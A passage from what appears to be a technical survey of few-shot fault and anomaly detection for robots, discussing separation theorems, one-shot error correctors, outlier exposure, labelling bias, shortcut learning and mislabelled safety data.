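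Allowing arbitrary past data suits a robot because its normal frames don't have to be arranged in any particular way. The fault's distribution, however, must not be too concentrated in a small region. If a slightly turned peg always lands among the normal frames in latent space, its distribution is concentrated where separation is hardest. The guarantee also disappears in low dimensions. With the same settings and 12 dimensions, it holds for only 0.8 past points, so it doesn't cover even one.

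### Correcting a pedestrian detector

Gorban, Burton and colleagues tested the idea by trying to correct a pedestrian-recognition network's errors without retraining it. The network, a version of the image classifier VGG-11, had learned from 114,000 image crops with a pedestrian and 375,000 without. It classified all of these correctly, but on new images it sometimes detected a pedestrian where there was none.

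Their corrector is a single linear rule that looks at 4,096 of the network's internal activations. If the activations fall on the error's side of a flat boundary, the corrector deletes the detection. The simplest version uses the direction from the average pedestrian to the error, as in the theorem for a ball. A better version, the *Fisher discriminant*, allows for the fact that activations vary more in some directions than in others. If $y$ is the error, $\bar{x}$ the average of the correct detections and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, the direction is

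$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(y - \bar{x})$$

This is the same rescaling as in the Mahalanobis distance. The formula gives the rule in one step, with no repeated training.

The experimenters chose 25 false detections at random and built a separate corrector for each. The simple version deleted its false detection every time, but it also deleted an average of 2.1% of the 114,000 correct pedestrian detections, or about 2,400. The Fisher version deleted the false detection and kept every correct one. For this version, the experimenters first reduced the 4,096 activations to 50 principal components (the directions in which the data vary most), because the full covariance matrix was too close to having no inverse. The Fisher version did equally well with 2,000 components.

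These results show that a one-example correction can leave the network's existing skills intact. They don't show that the corrector learned anything about other errors, because the only false detection in each test set was the one used to build the corrector, and the boundary passes through that point by construction.

One rule could also handle several known errors at once. Gorban and colleagues built a single Fisher corrector from 25 false detections, and it separated all of them from the pedestrians when it used more than the first 87 principal components, but not when it used 50. So a representation large enough for one error can be too small for a group of them.

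A test on a street video from Nottingham addresses learning more directly. In 435 frames, the network made 2,896 correct detections and 189 false ones. Fisher correctors built from a few of the false detections removed considerably more false detections than they had learned from, while removing few correct detections of pedestrians. They removed more correct detections as the number of training errors grew. Since all the errors came from one short video, some of the extra false detections removed may have been the same object in neighbouring frames. Even this limited generalisation would be useful for a robot that passes the same workbench hundreds of times a day.

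The number of pedestrians lost also varied between videos. For two further videos, Gorban, Burton and colleagues used support vector machines, which find a linear boundary by repeated optimisation. In one video, the corrector removed all 31 false detections and lost one of 490 pedestrians. In the other, it removed nine false detections but lost 118 of 4,288 pedestrians, which would make it a poor choice for a network used to stop a vehicle.

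### Why separation does not guarantee recognition

The theorem for a ball is about isolating a known point and does not imply that the next fault will fall on the same side of the cut. Under the theorem's assumptions, if the second fault is another independent random point from the ball, the probability that it lands in the first fault's cap is at most $\frac{1}{2}(1-t^2)^{n/2}$, the same bound as for a normal point. In 100 dimensions with $t = 1/\sqrt{2}$, this bound is about $4 \times 10^{-16}$. Because other points are so unlikely to land in the cap, the rule avoids false alarms but will almost certainly miss a second fault.

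A rule can generalise from one fault only if faults of the same kind cluster together. Two images of a missing peg should have similar latent vectors, and both should be far from the vectors of images with the peg in place. Gorban and colleagues extended their theorems to this case in 2021. They replace each point with a small ball of radius $R$, which represents a cluster, and look for a linear rule that separates every point in one cluster from every point in the others.

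If the cluster's centre is random, such a rule exists with a probability above $1-\delta$ as long as the number of other clusters is less than

$$\frac{\delta}{C}\left(\frac{q}{\xi}\right)^n, \qquad \xi = \frac{1}{2\alpha} + R\left(1 + \frac{1}{\alpha}\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the margin of the separation, and $C/q^n$ is the largest allowed ratio between the density of the cluster's centre and the uniform density. The proof is like the earlier one. Each existing cluster excludes the new centre from a ball of radius at most $\xi$, and in high dimensions such balls take up very little of the volume.

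With $\alpha = q = 0.9$, $C = 1$ and a failure probability of 1%, the formula allows up to about 93,000 clusters of radius 0.1 in 100 dimensions, but only 30 in 50 dimensions. If the clusters shrink to single points, it allows about $9 \times 10^{18}$ in 100 dimensions, so even a modest spread greatly weakens the guarantee. With these settings, the guarantee disappears once the radius exceeds about 0.16.

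This fills part of the gap, since the rule now covers faults that nobody has seen yet. However, the rule uses the centre of the cluster, and one labelled fault isn't enough to locate it. In a tight cluster, the labelled fault is at least close to the centre. Suppose the origin is the average of the data and the centre is at distance 1 from it. If the cluster has a radius $R$ of up to 0.5, the inner product of any two members is at least $(1-R)^2$. For a radius of 0.1 this is 0.81, so all the other members extend far in the direction of the labelled one, and a rule based on that example should catch them. For a radius of 0.5 the inner product can be as low as 0.25, so the rule could miss some of them.

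Clusters can also be long and thin. Gorban, Grechuk and colleagues prove similar results for ellipsoids, provided that a cluster's orientation does not determine where its centre is. In their example where this condition fails, the cluster's longest axis has a length of at least 1 and points along the line from the origin to the cluster's centre. No rule of this form can separate that cluster even from the origin.

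The turned peg may be such a case. As the angle increases from 0 to 90 degrees, the latent vector probably moves along a continuous path that starts among the normal frames. Faults between 30 and 90 degrees would then form a stretched cluster with one end close to the normal data. Images of a missing peg are more likely to form a compact cluster, because an empty hole looks much the same every time.

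### Distance, spread and dimension

Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022) developed a theory of few-shot learning, in which a learner must recognise new examples of a class after seeing only a few. In their theory, the learner's error depends on how far apart the classes are, how much each class spreads around its centre, and how many directions it spreads in. A simplified calculation for the robot shows how these quantities together affect the error.

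Let $\mu_0$ be the centre of the normal latent vectors, $\mu_1$ the centre of one kind of fault, and $d$ the distance between them. Assume the faults lie at a distance $R$ from $\mu_1$, spread evenly over $D$ directions. The robot has plenty of normal frames, so it can estimate $\mu_0$ well, but it has only one labelled fault, $y = \mu_1 + \eta$, where $\eta$ is that example's deviation from $\mu_1$. The detector classifies a new frame as a fault if its latent vector is closer to $y$ than to $\mu_0$.

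For a new fault $x = \mu_1 + \delta$, write $\Delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$. Expanding the squares gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|x-\mu_0\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\|x-y\|^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(d^2 - R^2) + \delta\cdot(\Delta+\eta)$$

The detector misses the fault if this is negative. The first term on the right is fixed. The second varies from fault to fault, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about $R\sqrt{(d^2+R^2)/D}$. If this variation is roughly normal, the miss rate is

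$$H\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{D}\,(d^2-R^2)}{2R\sqrt{d^2+R^2}}\right)$$

where $H(u)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution above $u$. The table gives some values of this formula.

| Distance between centres | Miss rate, 3 directions | Miss rate, 12 directions | Miss rate, 50 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.8R$ | 60% | 69% | 84% |
| $R$ | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| $1.5R$ | 27% | 11% | 0.7% |
| $2R$ | 12% | 1% | under 0.01% |

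When $D$ is large, two random faults deviate from their centre in nearly perpendicular directions, so by Pythagoras's theorem they are about $\sqrt{2}\,R$ apart. The distance from a fault to the normal centre is about $\sqrt{d^2+R^2}$. A new fault is therefore typically closer to the labelled fault than to the normal centre only if $d$ exceeds $R$, which is why the turning point is at $d = R$. More dimensions reduce the random variation around these distances, which helps when $d > R$ and hurts when $d < R$.

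False alarms are much rarer than misses under this rule. With 12 directions, equal spread in the normal frames and the faults, and centres $1.5R$ apart, fewer than 1% of normal frames raise an alarm, while about 11% of faults go undetected. Misses are more common because the labelled fault, unlike the normal average, is not at the centre of its cluster, which puts the boundary too close to the centre of the faults. Moving the boundary towards the normal data would correct this, but the right amount depends on $R$, and a single example gives no information about its cluster's spread.

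Additional examples help mainly by bringing the average closer to the true centre. With $m$ examples, the average of their latent vectors is about $R/\sqrt{m}$ from the centre, so $R^2/m$ replaces $R^2$ in $d^2-R^2$ and $d^2+R^2$. For 12 directions, using five examples instead of one lowers the miss rate from 11% to about 1% when the centres are $1.5R$ apart, and from 69% to about 20% when they are $0.8R$ apart. The first few examples therefore help far more than later ones, provided they show different instances of the fault. Forty consecutive frames of one hand, for example, have almost the same deviation from the centre, so averaging them hardly helps.

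The number of directions $D$ is usually much smaller than the length of the latent vector. If the variances along the cluster's principal axes are $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$, a common measure of the *effective dimension* is

$$D = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Data with twelve equal variances has an effective dimension of 12, while data with two variances of 4 and 0.04 has an effective dimension of only 1.02. The pedestrian detector had 4,096 activations, but two standard tests suggested that only 13 or 45 principal components of the pedestrian data were meaningful. Turned pegs differ mainly in angle, so their effective dimension may be close to 1. Hands vary in position, posture and lighting, so they have a higher effective dimension but probably also a larger spread.

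The direction of the spread also matters. When the fault cluster is not round, the variance of $\delta\cdot\Delta$ is $\Delta^\top \Sigma_1 \Delta$, where $\Sigma_1$ is the covariance matrix of the faults. This variance is large if the faults vary along the line towards the normal data. A turned peg is again the unfavourable case, for the same reason as in the theorem about ellipsoids.

An engineer can estimate all these quantities from a few dozen recordings of a staged fault before deciding how many labels to ask for when a new fault appears. The estimates apply only to the staged fault, and the quantities may be quite different for a new kind of fault.

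### Training with one outlier photograph

In *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) tested how few abnormal images a detector needs. They used photographs of everyday things. One class, such as ships, counted as normal, and the detector had to give higher anomaly scores to images of all the other classes. It trained on the normal images and some *outliers*, random photographs from a separate collection. None of the outliers came from the classes used as anomalies in the test.

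"One-shot" here means one image of something that is not normal. A robot's supervisor labels an actual fault, which should resemble future faults of its kind more closely than a random photograph does. However, the supervisor usually wants the detector to find small differences within one scene, whereas most random photographs differ from the normal class in almost every respect.

#### Two ways to use an outlier

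The experiments compared an ordinary classifier with a *hypersphere classifier*. Both use a network $\phi$ that turns an image into a vector. The ordinary classifier then draws a flat boundary with the normal images on one side. The normal region on that side has no outer limit, so an image completely unlike the normal images can still count as normal.

The hypersphere classifier draws the normal images towards a single point, the origin, and pushes outliers away from it. Its loss for one image is

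$$\ell(x) = \begin{cases} \|\phi(x)\|^2 & \text{if } x \text{ is normal} \\ -\log\left(1 - e^{-\|\phi(x)\|^2}\right) & \text{if } x \text{ is an outlier} \end{cases}$$

and its anomaly score is $\|\phi(x)\|^2$. An outlier with a squared distance of 0.1 from the origin has a loss of 2.35. At a squared distance of 1 the loss is 0.46, and at 4 it is only 0.02. The push is therefore strong near the normal images and fades as the outlier moves away. Liznerski and colleagues found that replacing the squared distance with $\sqrt{\|\phi(x)\|^2+1}-1$, which grows more slowly for distant images, worked best.

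The loss shows one way a single outlier can make a large difference. Without any outliers, the network could reach a loss of zero by mapping every image to the origin, which is complete feature collapse. With one outlier in the training set, that solution has an infinite loss because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The artificial black and white images serve a similar purpose in the robot's GP. But ruling out collapse only forces the network to separate the normal images from that one outlier, which it can do using any feature on which they differ.

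#### From one outlier to all of them

With all the available outliers, the hypersphere classifier and the ordinary classifier performed almost equally well. Their average AUROCs were 0.959 and 0.961 on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and 0.973 and 0.977 on 30 classes from ImageNet. Deep SVDD, a one-class method that has the same loss as the basic hypersphere classifier when there are no outliers, scored 0.648 on CIFAR-10 and 0.611 on ImageNet.

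Liznerski and colleagues then varied the number of outliers from one to the full collection. The hypersphere classifier did better with very few outliers. The ordinary classifier overtook it at about 8 outliers on CIFAR-10, and at about 32 on ImageNet and on a set of bird photos. On ImageNet, the ordinary classifier with around 256 random outliers also did better than the best earlier method that used no outliers, which had an AUROC of 0.916.

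The results were different on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which contain small grey images of digits and clothing. The hypersphere classifier did well with a single outlier and hardly improved with more, while the ordinary classifier needed many. Liznerski and colleagues attribute this to the lower dimensionality of the images. In such cases the shape of the boundary seems to matter more, because a flat boundary based on a few outliers misses anomalies in too many other directions. A robot's camera images of one workbench may be closer to this case than to ImageNet, since the same few objects appear in every frame. A closed boundary around the normal data, like the one a GP with an uncertainty term gives, would then suit them better.

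In another experiment, all the outliers came from a few classes of CIFAR-100. Using more classes improved detection on CIFAR-10, but one class was enough for good results. For example, a network trained to tell cars from beavers was competitive at detecting images of things other than cars, although the test contained no beavers. This is evidence that a network can learn from one type of outlier, but it saw many images of that type.

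#### The best and the worst single image

The best-known result is for training with exactly one outlier. For each normal class, Liznerski and colleagues searched for the outlier photograph that gave the best detector and, separately, the one that gave the worst. The table compares the average AUROC for these images with the results for no outliers and for all outliers.

| Outliers used in training | CIFAR-10, hypersphere | CIFAR-10, ordinary classifier | ImageNet, hypersphere | ImageNet, ordinary classifier |
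|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Deep SVDD) | 0.648 | n/a | 0.611 | n/a |
| Worst single image | 0.433 | 0.316 | 0.392 | 0.263 |
| Best single image | 0.777 | 0.699 | 0.793 | 0.755 |
| All | 0.959 | 0.961 | 0.973 | 0.977 |

With the best single outlier image, the hypersphere classifier averaged 0.793 on ImageNet, which the abstract describes as "decent performance". This is about the same as with 32 random outliers, well above the result with no outliers, and far below the result with all the outliers. Scores varied widely between classes, with 0.911 for airliners but only 0.667 for bikinis.

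With the worst image, every average in the table falls below chance. A score of 0.263 means that the detector rates the normal image as more anomalous in nearly three-quarters of the pairs of anomalous and normal images. For dragonflies, the ordinary classifier ranged from 0.136 with the worst image to 0.848 with the best. The hypersphere classifier was less sensitive to the choice of image, but it still appears to have performed worse with a bad outlier than with none. The comparison between rows is only approximate, because the single-image networks were trained for less time and with fewer variations of each image, and the search covered only ten of the 30 ImageNet classes.

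The search used the test results to choose the images. It started with 64 random photographs for each normal class and trained a separate detector with each of them. It then measured every detector's AUROC on the full test set, kept the most successful photographs and replaced some of them with similar ones. After 50 rounds, it had evaluated more than 3,000 candidates per class. This would be impractical for a real robot, because measuring the AUROC requires a large set of labelled faults, and anyone with such a set would train on it directly.

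The figure of 0.793 therefore shows that a suitable image exists, but not how to find it in advance. Choosing the highest of thousands of results also favours lucky training runs, because each result averages only two. A simpler search of random images gave similar best results of 0.765 for the hypersphere classifier on CIFAR-10 and 0.795 on ImageNet. This suggests that good outliers are not extremely rare, although the random search also chose its best images by their test results.

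The best outlier images shared some features. For ships, the best outliers for the hypersphere classifier were all brownish outdoor photographs, while the worst more often resembled the normal images in colour. Liznerski and colleagues suggest that when there are very few outliers, those close to the normal data may be less useful, although earlier work with larger collections found them helpful. They based this on looking at the selected images, so it is more a hypothesis than a finding.

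An experiment with filtered images fits the same explanation. When the researchers blurred all the CIFAR-10 images, leaving mainly colours and broad shapes, the hypersphere classifier still reached an AUROC of 0.775 with the best single outlier. When they removed the broad features and kept the edges, the AUROC fell to 0.688. One outlier seems to help most when coarse differences such as colour are enough to identify the anomalies. Colour is enough to identify a hand over a grey workbench, but a peg turned by 40 degrees differs from a straight one mainly in its edges.

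#### When normal images vary or defects are small

The hypersphere classifier and the ordinary classifier both needed more outliers to get close to their best results when the normal data were more varied. Liznerski and colleagues reversed the original task, so that nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes were normal and one was abnormal. Even with all the outliers, the AUROC was only 0.848 for the hypersphere classifier and 0.866 for the ordinary one. On ImageNet, with 29 normal classes, both reached about 0.88.

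A single example is more likely to be enough for a robot that repeats one motion in a laboratory. A mobile robot that works in many rooms is more like the reversed task, and may need labelled examples from several rooms before its detector learns to tell faults from ordinary differences between rooms.

Random photographs hardly helped detect small defects, because a photograph of a cat, for example, contains no information about what a damaged screw thread looks like. Liznerski and colleagues tested this on MVTec-AD, a collection of photographs of manufactured objects such as screws, bottles and cables, some of them damaged. The number of outliers made little difference. Even with the entire ImageNet collection as outliers, the hypersphere classifier averaged 0.701 and the ordinary classifier 0.661, while the best methods for this dataset score around 0.99.

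Examples of real damage might have done much better, but the experiments did not include any. Liznerski and colleagues note that other researchers have had success on MVTec-AD with artificial defects or pretrained features. The experiments therefore show that an outlier has to differ from the normal data in a way that is relevant to the faults, but one labelled fault may still be useful for subtle problems.

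Pretraining can sometimes remove the need for outliers. Liznerski and colleagues also tested CLIP, a network trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. They compared each image with the phrase "a photo of something" and with a phrase that named the normal class. Without further training, this gave an AUROC of 0.985 on CIFAR-10 and 0.999 on ImageNet, far better than the results with one well-chosen outlier. CLIP had probably learned about most of these objects from its captions, so the test is easier than recognising a fault in an unfamiliar machine. On MVTec-AD, the same method scored only 0.564.

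The results on MVTec-AD also varied widely between objects. When trained with all the outliers, the ordinary classifier and the hypersphere classifier both scored about 0.95 on damaged tiles. On screws, they scored 0.620 and 0.419 respectively, while Deep SVDD, trained without outliers, scored 0.495.

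## How a labelled fault misleads the detector

The worst outlier photographs made detectors perform worse than chance, but those were random pictures with no connection to the anomalies in the test. A real fault labelled by a supervisor usually improves detection of faults that look like it, but it can also stop the detector from catching quite different faults, including some it would have found easily without any labels.

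### What one kind of anomaly does to the others

Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, measured this by training detectors in pairs. One detector learned from normal data only, and the other learned from the same normal data plus one kind of anomaly. They set each threshold so that about 5% of normal cases raised an alarm, then compared recall on every kind of anomaly separately. The difference in recall $R$ is the *relative scoring bias*:

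$$\xi = R_{\text{with labels}} - R_{\text{normal only}}$$

A positive value means that the labels helped.

In the clearest experiment, the normal data were 6,000 small greyscale images of tops from Fashion-MNIST. The labelled anomalies were 600 images of shirts, which look much like tops, 600 of sneakers, which look different, or an equal mix of the two. One detector, Deep SVDD, was trained only on the normal data. The other, Deep SAD, adds labelled anomalies to the same method. The table gives recall in percent, averaged over 100 training runs.

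| Test images | Normal data only | With shirts | With sneakers | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirts | 9 | 71 | 11 | 69 |
| Pullovers | 13 | 90 | 13 | 90 |
| Coats | 14 | 92 | 13 | 91 |
| Dresses | 17 | 24 | 16 | 23 |
| Bags | 49 | 38 | 80 | 63 |
| Trousers | 32 | 7 | 31 | 5 |
| Boots | 92 | 29 | 100 | 95 |
| Sandals | 30 | 26 | 99 | 92 |
| Sneakers | 55 | 12 | 100 | 100 |

When shirts were the labelled anomaly, recall rose by 77 to 78 percentage points on pullovers and coats but fell by 63 points on boots, which the detector trained only on normal data had caught almost every time. Average recall across the eight classes other than shirts hides these changes, because it rose only from 38% to 40%. Without pullovers and coats, average recall on the remaining six classes fell from 46% to 23%.

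With sneakers as the labelled fault, Deep SAD's recall rose on footwear and bags and stayed about the same on the other classes. The hypersphere classifier's recall on trousers, however, fell from 32% to 11% with the same sneakers.

The pattern is similar in the other two datasets. One contains satellite measurements of soil, with very damp grey soil as the normal class. Labelling damp grey soil raised recall on ordinary grey soil from 45% to 92%. But it lowered recall on soil with vegetation stubble from 40% to 19% and on cotton crops from 96% to 80%. Labelling red soil, which differs more from the normal class, improved recall on every class.

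The last dataset contains radio recordings from a mobile network, some of which include an attacker's signal. Labelling one narrowband attack raised recall on the two narrowband attacks from near zero to 99% and 93%, but lowered recall on the two wideband attacks from 99% to 38% and 50%. Labelling a wideband attack did no harm but helped little, because the detector already caught the wideband attacks and still missed at least 94% of the narrowband ones.

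Similarly, in the GP calculation with two labels, a fault label close to the normal data widened the safe zone on the opposite side, while a distant one barely changed it. Labelling a turned peg is therefore riskier than labelling a hand, even though the detector needs the peg label much more.

The threshold explains part of the loss. Ye and colleagues show that if scores follow normal distributions, recall at a 5% false alarm rate is

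$$R = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_0 - 1.645\,\sigma_0}{\sigma_a}\right)$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the mean and standard deviation of the normal scores, $\mu_a$ and $\sigma_a$ are those of the anomalies, and $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Suppose normal scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and scores for caught cables have mean 3 and standard deviation 1. Recall on cables is then 91%. If labelling a turned peg doubles the spread of the normal scores, because slightly crooked pegs now look risky, the threshold has to rise from 1.645 to 3.29. Recall on cables falls to 39%, although the cables' own scores have not changed. In a system with a fixed threshold, such as ILeSiA, the same change would appear as extra false alarms.

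These experiments used hundreds or thousands of labelled anomalies of one kind, so they don't measure the effect of a single example. In all the detectors, the labels changed the network that produces the latent vector. ILeSiA trains its encoder without labels, which may limit the damage, but a label can still change ILeSiA's length scales.

Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues (2024), in *Reimagining Anomalies*, found a related effect with handwritten digits in seven colours. Red digits and the digit one in any colour counted as normal, and everything else, such as a green seven, was an anomaly. A classifier trained with coloured letters as outliers reached an AUROC of 0.98. When they trained it on real anomalies instead, but only blue ones, it reached 0.75. Assuming it separated the blue anomalies perfectly from normal digits and each colour made up a sixth of the test anomalies, its average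 AUROC on the other five colours was only about 0.70.

The detector that scored 0.98 had seen many varied outliers. Deep SVDD, which trained on normal data alone, averaged 0.77 over seven tasks of this type. The experiment therefore shows that varied but irrelevant outliers can help a detector more than real anomalies of one colour. It doesn't show that training on the blue anomalies was worse than training on no anomalies.

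To find out what the classifier had learned, the researchers trained a second network to alter anomalies until the classifier accepted them as normal. The altered images looked roughly like normal digits when the anomaly was a blue zero, but not when it was a cyan five or a yellow eight. This suggests that the classifier had learned how blue anomalies differ from normal digits, but not how the others do.

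### When the detector learns an incidental feature

A single labelled fault differs from the normal frames in many ways, and the label doesn't show which difference matters. Suppose a supervisor labels a hand in a dark glove as a fault. One latent number tracks the shape of the hand and another tracks the darkness of the glove. The labelled frame is at $(1, 1)$ and a safe frame is at $(0, 0)$. With a prior deviation of 1 and length scales of 1 for both numbers, a bare hand at $(1, 0)$ gets a score of 1.00. But the GP can also fit both labels using darkness alone. If it does this by increasing the length scale for shape to 10, the bare hand's score drops to 0.11 and the robot carries on.

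Researchers call this a *shortcut*, or the *Clever Hans effect*, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reading its master's reactions. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) describes a test in which photographs of horses were the anomalies. Roughly a fifth of them had a watermark in the lower left corner. The detector produced maps of the pixels that raised its anomaly score, and for some images the maps highlighted the watermark instead of the horse. For others, they highlighted bars and fences, because many of the horses were jumping or standing in enclosures.

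The detector can also tie a fault too closely to the moment in the task when it was labelled. Suppose labels for the closed door have shortened ILeSiA's length scale for time to 0.1, and the supervisor labels a caught cable at time 0.8. The same cable at time 0.4 has a similarity to the labelled frame of at most $e^{-8}$, or about 0.0003, so the label has practically no effect there. The novelty term may still catch the fault, but only if the frame looks sufficiently unlike a normal one. Staging the caught cable at two or three different times would be better than removing time from the input, since the detector needs that input for the door.

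Shortcuts also arise when the normal and faulty examples come from different places. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, reproduced a situation from early in the COVID-19 pandemic. They combined 2,597 older chest X-rays of people without the disease with a newer collection of 342 positive and 193 negative cases. A classifier built on a pretrained medical image network reached 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. It classified every test image from the older collection correctly, but wrongly classified 40% of the negative cases in the newer one as positive. The pretrained network treated some pairs of X-rays as similar because both images had written annotations.

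An engineer could easily create the same problem by recording all the normal runs on Monday and staging all the faults on Tuesday, when the light was different. A test on recordings from those two days would give excellent results even if the detector had learned only the difference in light. Recording both kinds of run on both days takes little extra effort and removes the connection between lighting and faults.

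A feature that predicts a fault may be a real cause of it. *Hidden Clues in WM-811K* (2026) examined maps of defective chips on semiconductor wafers and tried to predict the type of defect from the wafer's layout alone. The macro-F1 score, which averages a combination of precision and recall over the classes, was 0.38. The layout may be a shortcut in the dataset, but manufacturing some layouts may also cause certain defects. Similarly, a crowded workbench could be a coincidence in one recording or a real cause of caught cables, and one example isn't enough to tell which.

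#### Shortcuts without any labels

Training on normal data alone does not avoid the problem. Kauffmann and colleagues tested a simple detector that measures the pixel distance from a new image to its neighbours in the normal data. It seemed to work well on five types of product from MVTec-AD, with an F1 score of 0.92 and a miss rate of 4%. When they switched to a method of shrinking the images that smooths fine detail, the F1 score fell to 0.80 and the miss rate rose to 26%, even though the new images were of better quality.

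The detector had been adding up small differences in fine texture across the whole image, including the background. Smoothing removed these differences and lowered every score, so many defects no longer reached the threshold. PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector that compares features of small image patches, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. Blurring the images before scoring nearly eliminated the drop, with the simple detector going from 0.94 to 0.93 and PatchCore from 0.97 to 0.96. Blur would be a bad choice for a fault that consists of fine detail, such as a thin cable.

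Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these effects more to the models' design than to the data. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues had already reached the same conclusion in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) and proposed combining several types of detector so that their weaknesses cancel out. This should help if one detector responds to texture and another to shape, but two detectors that use the same encoder may well share its shortcuts.

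#### Breaking the connection

Counterexamples are the most direct remedy. After labelling the gloved hand, the supervisor can label a bare hand as risky and a dark cloth on the bench as safe, so that darkness alone no longer explains the labels. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) proposes creating such images automatically.

The supervisor can also mark where the fault is. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* tested this on MVTec-AD by adding one damaged example of each defect type, or three to eight images per product, with the damaged pixels marked. The training loss raised the score inside the marked area and lowered it elsewhere, so the background of a faulty image counted as normal. The AUROC for finding damaged pixels rose from 0.92 to 0.96 on average, and from 0.81 to 0.97 for pills. Random photographs had hardly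 helped on this dataset, so a few well-annotated real defects appear to be much more useful. However, the test measured only how well the detector located known types of damage, not whether it recognised new ones.

Refitting only the last stage of a detector may not remove a shortcut. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) trained four kinds of image classifier on data with misleading watermarks, backgrounds or sampling. The early layers contributed to the shortcut mostly by encoding the misleading feature, and the later layers mostly by losing the useful one.

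### When a fault comes in degrees

A peg can be turned by any angle, but one labelled example shows only one angle. The grasp fails when the peg is turned more than about 30 degrees. Suppose a detector gives each new image the label of the example with the closest angle, and its only safe example is a straight peg. If the supervisor labels a peg turned by 80 degrees as risky, the boundary between safe and risky lies at 40 degrees, so the detector misses a peg at 35. If the labelled peg is at 40 degrees instead, the boundary lies at 20, and the robot stops for some pegs it could have picked up.

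Labelling examples on both sides of the limit corrects this. A safe example at 25 degrees and a risky one at 35 put the boundary at 30. The supervisor can find such a pair by repeatedly halving the interval that contains the limit. For example, if the limit is between 0 and 90 degrees, and grasps fail at 45, succeed at 22.5, fail at 34 and succeed at 28, these four trials narrow the interval to about six degrees. This works provided that each grasp clearly succeeds or fails and the encoder preserves the angle well enough.

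This needs more than one example, and the peg may also turn the other way. The examples that best locate the boundary are also those closest to the normal data, and in the experiments of Ye and colleagues, such examples most worsened the detection of other classes. After adding them, an engineer should check that the detector still catches hands and cables.

### Labels that start too early or too late

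A supervisor who stops the arm a second after a hand appears has already let 20 frames of the fault go by. If the software labels everything before the button press as safe, those frames contradict the ones that follow. When a GP has $n$ safe labels and $m$ risky labels for practically identical frames, its mean there is

$$\mu = \frac{m}{n + m + \sigma_n^2/\sigma_p^2}$$

which is almost exactly the share of risky labels. Suppose the hand stays in view for four seconds, and the supervisor marks only the last second. With 60 safe labels, 20 risky ones, a prior deviation of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, the score is about 0.29, so the next hand of this kind raises no alarm. Before the supervisor labelled anything, novelty alone would probably have stopped the robot.

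Vanc and colleagues avoid this by leaving out the unlabelled frames of a run with a fault. A late label can still distort the test results. In one Open Door run, the door was open before the supervisor marked it as risky, and the detector gave those earlier frames high scores too. Vanc and colleagues consider those scores reasonable, but the frames would count as false alarms in a strict comparison with the labels.

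If the label starts too early, ordinary frames count as risky and the robot stops unnecessarily. This is annoying, but the supervisor at least sees the alarm and can correct it.

Even careful annotators need a rule for when a failure begins, and researchers use different ones. *FailureSpot* (2026) marks the first moment when the robot stops making meaningful progress. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) has a language model look for the first irreversible mistake, or the point where the robot clearly can't recover. For *SAFE* (2025), people marked the moment when they would have taken over, usually after the robot had been stuck for a few seconds or had tried a grasp several times. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) also uses a model to label the videos, marking the earliest point where the mistake that caused the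 failure becomes apparent.

Suppose an arm misses a cup at four seconds, keeps trying until nine seconds and then freezes. Depending on the labelling rule, an annotator might put the start of the failure anywhere in those five seconds, a range of 100 frames at 20 frames per second. SAFE's annotators also marked only failed runs, although successful runs may contain brief signs of failure.

With enough data, roughly timed failure labels seem to do little harm. *ActProbe* (2026) labelled every step of a failed run as a failure, including the ordinary steps at the beginning, and compared this with a label that rises gradually from 0 to 1 over the run. On one set of simulated tasks, the AUROC for whole runs was 0.916 with the constant label and 0.931 with the rising one. On another set, it was 0.980 with the constant label and 0.979 with the rising one. For the earliest warnings, the constant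 label was better in two of three comparisons on familiar tasks.

Successful runs probably correct the error in this case, because they contain similar opening steps with the opposite label. A robot with one labelled fault has much less data to average over. The supervisor should therefore label only frames where the fault is clearly visible and discard a second or two on either side.

### When a hazard gets a safe label

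Suppose the detector stops the arm because the supervisor's hand is in view. The supervisor was only straightening the peg, so they reject the alarm and the software stores the frame as safe. This mistake is easy to make because the supervisor judged the situation safe, but the detector now has an example in which a hand is acceptable.

In a GP with a prior deviation of 1 and a length scale of 1, a hand at distance 4 from the nearest safe frame scores 1.00. The wrong label reduces this score to 0 and creates a safe zone that extends 0.54 in every direction. Refitting can enlarge the zone, because the length scales of the numbers that identify hands may grow if hands no longer predict risk. With a length scale of 3, the zone would extend 1.61, and a different glove or hand position might also pass without an alarm.

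Labelling a safe situation as risky does less harm than labelling a risky one as safe. If the supervisor labels an unfamiliar but harmless shadow as risky, its score stays near 1, where it already was. A wrong risky label among the normal frames can cause many false alarms, but each one stops the robot and gives the supervisor a chance to correct the label. A wrong safe label causes no alarm to prompt a correction, so the supervisor may not notice the mistake until there is an accident.

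Adding correct labels is also a slow way to repair the damage. If a two-second recording has put 40 frames wrongly labelled safe into the training data, then by the formula for conflicting labels, the supervisor has to add about 35 risky labels on nearly identical frames before the score passes 0.5 again. Deleting the wrong labels is much simpler, but the software has to record which correction produced each label.

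Someone with access to the feedback buttons or the stored recordings could also mislabel a hazard deliberately, so that the detector accepts one object or situation. This is a form of *data poisoning*. Because the safe zone covers only a small part of the latent space, tests on other faults would give the same results. A system that learns from every correction on the factory floor offers more opportunities for this than one whose training data is fixed at installation. Ye and colleagues mention poisoning only in passing, and Vanc and colleagues don't test wrong labels, so it is unknown how easily this would work on a real robot.

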